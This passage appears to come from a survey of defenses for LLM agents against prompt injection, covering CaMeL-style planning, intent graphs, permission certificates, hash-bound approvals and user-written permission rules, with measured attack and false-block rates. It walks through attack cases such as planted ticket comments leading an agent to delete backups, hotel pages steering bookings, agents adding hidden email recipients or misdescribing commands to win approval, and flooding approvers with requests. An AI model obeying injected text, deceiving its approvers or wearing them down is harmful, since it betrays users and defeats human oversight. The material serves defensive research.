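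Agent Origin Sets also work at the level of whole sites, so Chrome relies on the critic, the injection classifier and the user to handle a hostile review on an allowed site. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of harmless tasks, depending on the model. That is higher than CaMeL's rate with policies on AgentDojo, although the tasks were different. However, SPIDES relies on website operators to label their pages correctly, and ordinary websites don't have these labels today.

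### What untrusted text can still decide

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose co-authors include Debenedetti, argue that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building narrower agents instead. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to approach this:

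| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | How the system treats that document |
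| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | The values the other model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's message after the model has chosen an action | The choice of action, if the text is in the user's message |

If the user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, a planted calendar entry can't add a recipient to a plan that already names one, but it can rewrite the body of the email. A CaMeL policy could refuse to send text that came from the calendar, but then the assistant couldn't send the schedule.

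CaMeL is also limited when the user tells the agent to follow a document. In three of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for instance by paying a bill. For one of these tasks, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out almost any instruction in the file. Without CaMeL's policies, the program carried out an attacker's instructions too. Turning the policies on blocked the attacks, but CaMeL's rules also make many legitimate tasks impossible.

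Garby and colleagues' own system handles these tasks through endorsement, a command in the program that marks a value as trusted. The planner must include the command before the agent reads the file, and a reviewer can see exactly where it applies. With endorsement, the system completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies. The attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing the contents of a payment file that the user had told the agent to follow.

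Debenedetti and colleagues had placed that same payment attack outside the threats CaMeL is meant to handle. This is a fair description of the design, but it leaves the user exposed when a legitimate action depends on what an outside document says, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email. An endorsement records that the user chose to trust the file, but confirming that the file is genuine would still take independent verification, such as checking it against the supplier's bank details in the company's accounts.

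Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that many jobs don't need this kind of delegation. They expect that an email assistant's choice of actions will rarely have to depend on what the emails say, so fixing the plan first should make the assistant only slightly less useful. The 13.4-point loss that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for the strongest models suggests a larger effect, though on a different kind of work. A company could also reserve the strict design for agents that handle payments and use a looser one where mistakes are easy to undo.

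Chrome's critic has a different weakness: it can miss a harmful action that fits the user's goal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hotel description that tells a booking assistant to always choose that hotel, or to reserve an expensive suite when the user wanted a simple room. If the user asked only for a hotel in a certain city, booking the attacker's hotel serves that goal. A critic that hasn't read the description would be unlikely to reject the booking, and the site would already be on the list of sites where the agent may act.

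Google addresses this by combining the critic with user confirmation, so the user would normally approve the booking before paying. The user could then notice the price of a suite, but would be less likely to notice that a cheaper or better hotel had been available, because the agent had already compared the options.

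## Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything: intent graphs and bound approvals

CaMeL fixes the agent's entire program before any outside text arrives, but a looser design fixes only the permissions. The agent can then read and change its plans as usual, while ordinary code compares each tool call with a list of permissions that a model wrote from the user's request. Shavit (2026) built such a system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* and measured what it stops and what its drawbacks are.

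### Turning the request into a graph

Before any tool runs, a model reads the user's request, the agent's system message and a catalog of the available tools. It then writes an intent graph, which divides the task into goals and records what the agent may do for each. The graph has five parts, *G* = (*V*, *E*, Λ, Π, *R*):

- *V* is the set of goals.
- *E* is the set of prerequisites. An edge from *u* to *v* means that goal *v* can't start until goal *u* is complete.
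- Λ(*v*) is the set of tools the agent may use for goal *v*.
- Π(*v*) is a test that a call's arguments must pass, for example that the recipient is the person the user named.
- *R*(*v*) records whether the agent may repeat the goal. In the tests, it always could.

The model's instructions are to list only tools the request plausibly needs. It should limit an argument only if the request itself determines the value, and leave open any value the agent will have to look up.

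An ordinary program then checks each call in four steps:

1. It looks for goals that allow the tool and whose prerequisites are complete. If it finds none, it blocks the call.
2. It tests the arguments against those goals' limits. If they fail every test, it flags the call for review.
3. It blocks the call if it would unlock a later step with administrative powers. This step never stopped a malicious call in the tests.
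4. It flags the call if its text overlaps with that of a call that failed in the previous 30 seconds.

The check takes about six microseconds. Injected text can't add anything to the graph, just as it can't add anything to CaMeL's program. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants a summary. The event's description contains an instruction to email an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The graph allows only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocks the email.

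### The backup deletion against the graph

For the request to summarize the open tickets and tidy up stale build files, the model might write this graph:

| Goal | Tool | Limit on arguments | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tickets | Fetch tickets | Open tickets only | None |
| Find the build files | List files | None | None |
| Remove the stale ones | Delete | None | Find the build files |

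The delete tool has no limit on its arguments because the user didn't say where the build files are. If the ticket's comment leads the agent to delete the backup folder, the call passes every step because the tool is on the list, the agent has already listed the files, and nothing tests the arguments.

If the user had named the build folder, the graph could limit deletions to that folder, and the program would flag the backup deletion. If the user had asked only for a summary, the graph would have no delete tool, and the program would block the call. The graph therefore protects best against kinds of actions the task never needs. When the task does need a kind of action, the protection depends on how much the user specified. The same was true of the product checkers when Yang and colleagues added the missing scope.

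Open limits are common. In Shavit's tests, 61.2% of goals left the arguments unrestricted, and the program allowed 10.6% of malicious calls.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Shavit tested the design by replaying AgentDojo logs from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and checking which calls the program would have stopped. The table covers 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of development. A task counts as blocked if the program refused at least one call outright, and as flagged if the program either refused a call or sent one for review.

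| Version | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and argument limits | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full graph, with prerequisites | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tool list and argument limits, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

These success rates count an attack as stopped if the program catches the first harmful call. Shavit's headline figure for the full graph, 3.3%, is higher because it counts an attack as stopped only if the program catches the first malicious call of any kind, even a harmless search.

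The tool list provides most of the protection. Prerequisites have the worst trade-off, since they cut the attack success rate by about two percentage points but nearly double the share of harmless tasks blocked. Some false blocks are unavoidable with a fixed list, because about 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool the model had left out.

Exempting lookups of the user's own data, such as mail and calendar searches, removed many false blocks without letting more harmful calls through. Shavit kept the check on web page requests because the address can carry data out. Exempting those requests too raised the full graph's attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

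A second model, which Shavit calls the guardian, reviews the calls that the program stops. It receives the request, the graph, the earlier calls and the stopped call, but no tool outputs. With lookups exempt and no prerequisites, it released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, which cut the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. The guardian can't see where an argument came from, which makes it less likely to release calls. It wouldn't catch the unrestricted backup deletion, because that call passes the program's check and is never sent for review.

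A much simpler defense did nearly as well. AgentDojo includes a filter that uses no graph; a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, about the same as without a defense. Shavit doesn't claim that the graph is better. The filter's results come from complete runs, whereas a replay can't show whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task or carry out the attack.

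Shavit also ran a live test with GPT-5.2, but the agent ignored the injection in all 20 runs, so the graph had nothing to prevent. The measured benefit therefore applies to an older, more easily misled agent. None of the attacks were adapted to the graph or the guardian.

The design also depends on the person typing being trustworthy. In simulated sessions where a different person took over partway through, the program detected the change no better than chance, because it built each new graph from the intruder's requests. It would have built graphs for the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign in the same way.

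### Three other places to put the decision

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* puts the check at a gateway in front of the service. The gateway turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never extend them. If the user asks to delete record 123 as a duplicate, the certificate covers only that record, and a call to delete record 124 fails.

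Models were poor at writing these certificates. Three open models recognized the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but got the exact records or limits right in only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 improper actions as drafts for later review but carried out none of them. It accepted most of these because the certificate left out a limit on an amount. The system completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review. It produced a draft in 36, and most of the rest failed because the agent's calls were malformed.

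Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, put the check on a phone, between the agent and the apps. Their system, AgentSentry, interprets the user's command, fills in a policy from templates, and denies everything the policy doesn't allow. The permissions expire when the task ends. In their single demonstration, the user asks the agent to register for an app, and the email with the verification code also contains an instruction to forward private mail. The policy allows the agent to read mail from the app's domain but not to send any, so the registration succeeds and the forwarding fails. However, this attack needed a kind of action, sending mail, that the task didn't.

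*Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco design that uses the authorization server, which decides what access an application gets. One model summarizes the user's task from the conversation, and a second model at the server judges whether the requested tool suits that task. Separate code checks that the application hasn't changed the call since the agent proposed it.

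In the hardest test, a simulated assistant had secret instructions to use an irrelevant tool while appearing helpful over several turns. The models wrongly permitted 10% to 20% of the irrelevant tools and blocked 1% to 7% of the relevant ones. The second model reads only the tool's name and description, so it would approve a delete tool for a clean-up task even if the target was the backup folder. The first model can also read earlier tool results, so an attacker could use them to influence the summary. The experiments didn't measure this risk, because the researchers gave the first model only the messages before the first tool call.

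All of these designs still rely on a model's reading of language at some step:

| Design | What the model has to interpret | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Intent graph | The request, and later any stopped calls | Tools, argument limits and order |
| Intent certificate | The request, including exact records and amounts | The certificate's limits and the standing permissions |
| AgentSentry | The command, to choose and fill in a policy | The policy, with everything else denied |
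| Cisco's server | The conversation, and whether a tool suits the task | That the call is the one the agent proposed |

In the first three designs, the model that sets the limits reads only what the user wrote, so text in a ticket can't influence it. But the code will enforce any mistake in those limits, as with Hossen's authority envelope.

### Approving exactly what will run

When a system isn't sure about a call, it often asks the user to approve it, and many agents write the text of that request themselves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent shows the user a harmless description and runs something else. In Weng's example, the user reads that the agent will apply recommended editor settings, but the command downloads and runs a program from a stranger's server.

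Weng proposes four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

1. A trusted program outside the agent generates the description from the action itself.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or what the action will destroy, even if the command obscures them.
3. The user sees the description and answers through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer.
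4. The approval is valid only for that exact action. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the action, and refuses to run anything with a different one.

The source of an action's description can matter more than which model reads it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, had 15 language models approve or refuse agents' actions. In one case, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when a trusted program listed both recipients.

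In that test, the trusted description raised the share of all attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The researchers did not test people, who may read such descriptions less carefully than the models do.

Accurate descriptions are also hard to produce for computer commands. Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, and every command it let through involved programs on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mainly because the program wasn't on the list. Trusting more programs would mean fewer prompts but let more misuse through. The prototype generates the descriptions and checks the hashes, but Weng only assumes that every action goes through it and that the user's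 channel is secure.

### An approval that no longer matches

Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder called "old-build". A trusted program shows that the folder contains 40 compiled files, and the user approves. The approval can still end up covering something the user never saw:

| What happens after the approval | Does the command change? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent substitutes the backup folder | Yes | Comparing the hash |
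| The agent repeats the deletion a week later, when the folder holds new files | No | Making the approval valid only once |
| Someone moves the backups into "old-build" before the deletion runs | No | Checking the folder's contents again just before deletion |

Developers have made the first two mistakes in practice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an early version of its system verified only the agent's stated intent, so an attacker could get an approval and then swap the action. A later version let attackers reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8% of attacks. Making each approval valid for only one use raised this to 100%.

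In the third case, the command stays the same but its effect changes. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and argues that users should approve the effect instead of the command. That requires the program to work out the effect in advance and check it again before acting.

These failures also occur in released products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in the other 5 it remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. *Loopjacking* (2026) found that some configurations of two agent frameworks, Agno and LangGraph, let an attacker swap in a different action after approval, while OpenAI's Agents framework kept the approval attached to the original action.

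Even a perfectly matched approval doesn't mean the user made a good decision, since the agent's summary of the ticket may already have persuaded them to delete the backups.

### Who should write the rules?

A product could let users write their own rules in advance instead of leaving these decisions to a model or a series of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

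One group approved or denied each action. For the second group, a model allowed 8 routine actions and sent the participant the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
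|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who had to approve each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

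The main reason is that participants rarely decided in advance whether to allow or block an action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

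Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user can reasonably accept help they didn't request. For example, every participant in the rules group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still about 32%, 40% and 61%, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

It's unclear why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules were protecting them, but Yan didn't test this. The groups also saw different sets of prompts, because some rules settled actions automatically. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. Participants didn't risk their own money or data.

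The study is also weak evidence against letting a model decide, because the automatic reviewer never blocked anything itself. It sent every overreaching action to a person, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked the 10 actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped all 7 overreaching ones and 3 of the 11 that the tasks required.

User-written rules don't remove the need for a model either, because something has to decide which tools count as spending or deleting. Yan built a model-based classifier to do this, though the study itself used hand-checked categories. In a separate test, the classifier failed to apply a "never" rule to 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

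### When the task needs more than the plan allowed

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals appear and outside conditions change during a task. Suppose the user limits deletions to the build folder, and the agent then reports that it can't finish the clean-up without removing the old backups. The obstacle could be real, or the agent could be repeating the claim that an attacker planted in the ticket. Either way, someone has to decide whether to widen the permission, and the reason to widen it comes from text the agent has read.

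Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, restrict which sources can contribute to the decision. Their system can use a document as information for the task, but not to choose a destination or widen access. The ticket could never authorize the deletion. An honest ticket from a colleague couldn't either, so the user would have to authorize it.

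*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests a system that compares the important values in each call, such as a recipient, with what the user intended. The system completed 46.7% of harmless tasks when it couldn't ask for confirmation and 93.3% when it could, so about half of the legitimate work depended on confirmations. The researchers have yet to study how well real people would answer the confirmation requests.

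People might answer requests for more access badly, because nearly all of them would be honest. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tasks contains an attack that makes the agent ask for more access, and 15% of ordinary tasks need a tool missing from the plan, as in Shavit's tests. Users would then get about 150 honest requests for every hostile one. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of prompts grew, and a long run of honest requests could have the same effect.

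An attacker can also request approval repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver who tires and found that floods of requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with accurate descriptions and exact approvals. They could measure flooding in seven agent systems, none of which limited the number of requests within a run.

Small extensions can also add up to something the user wouldn't have allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases where an action is acceptable alone but completes a sequence that the user had ruled out. For example, a user might let an agent read a customer list, then let it upload a report to a shared folder without realizing that the report contains the list.

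Keeping each extension narrow reduces the damage from a bad decision. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a user who wants to find and delete duplicate records first gives the agent permission only to search. After the user picks a record from the results, the gateway issues a second certificate for deleting that one record. An attacker can still influence which records the search finds, but can't use the search permission to delete them.

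Before asking the user anything, the system could also test the claim in the backup request that the clean-up needs the extra permission. A program could run the clean-up on a copy of the disk with the backups still in place. If the clean-up finishes, the agent doesn't need the permission.
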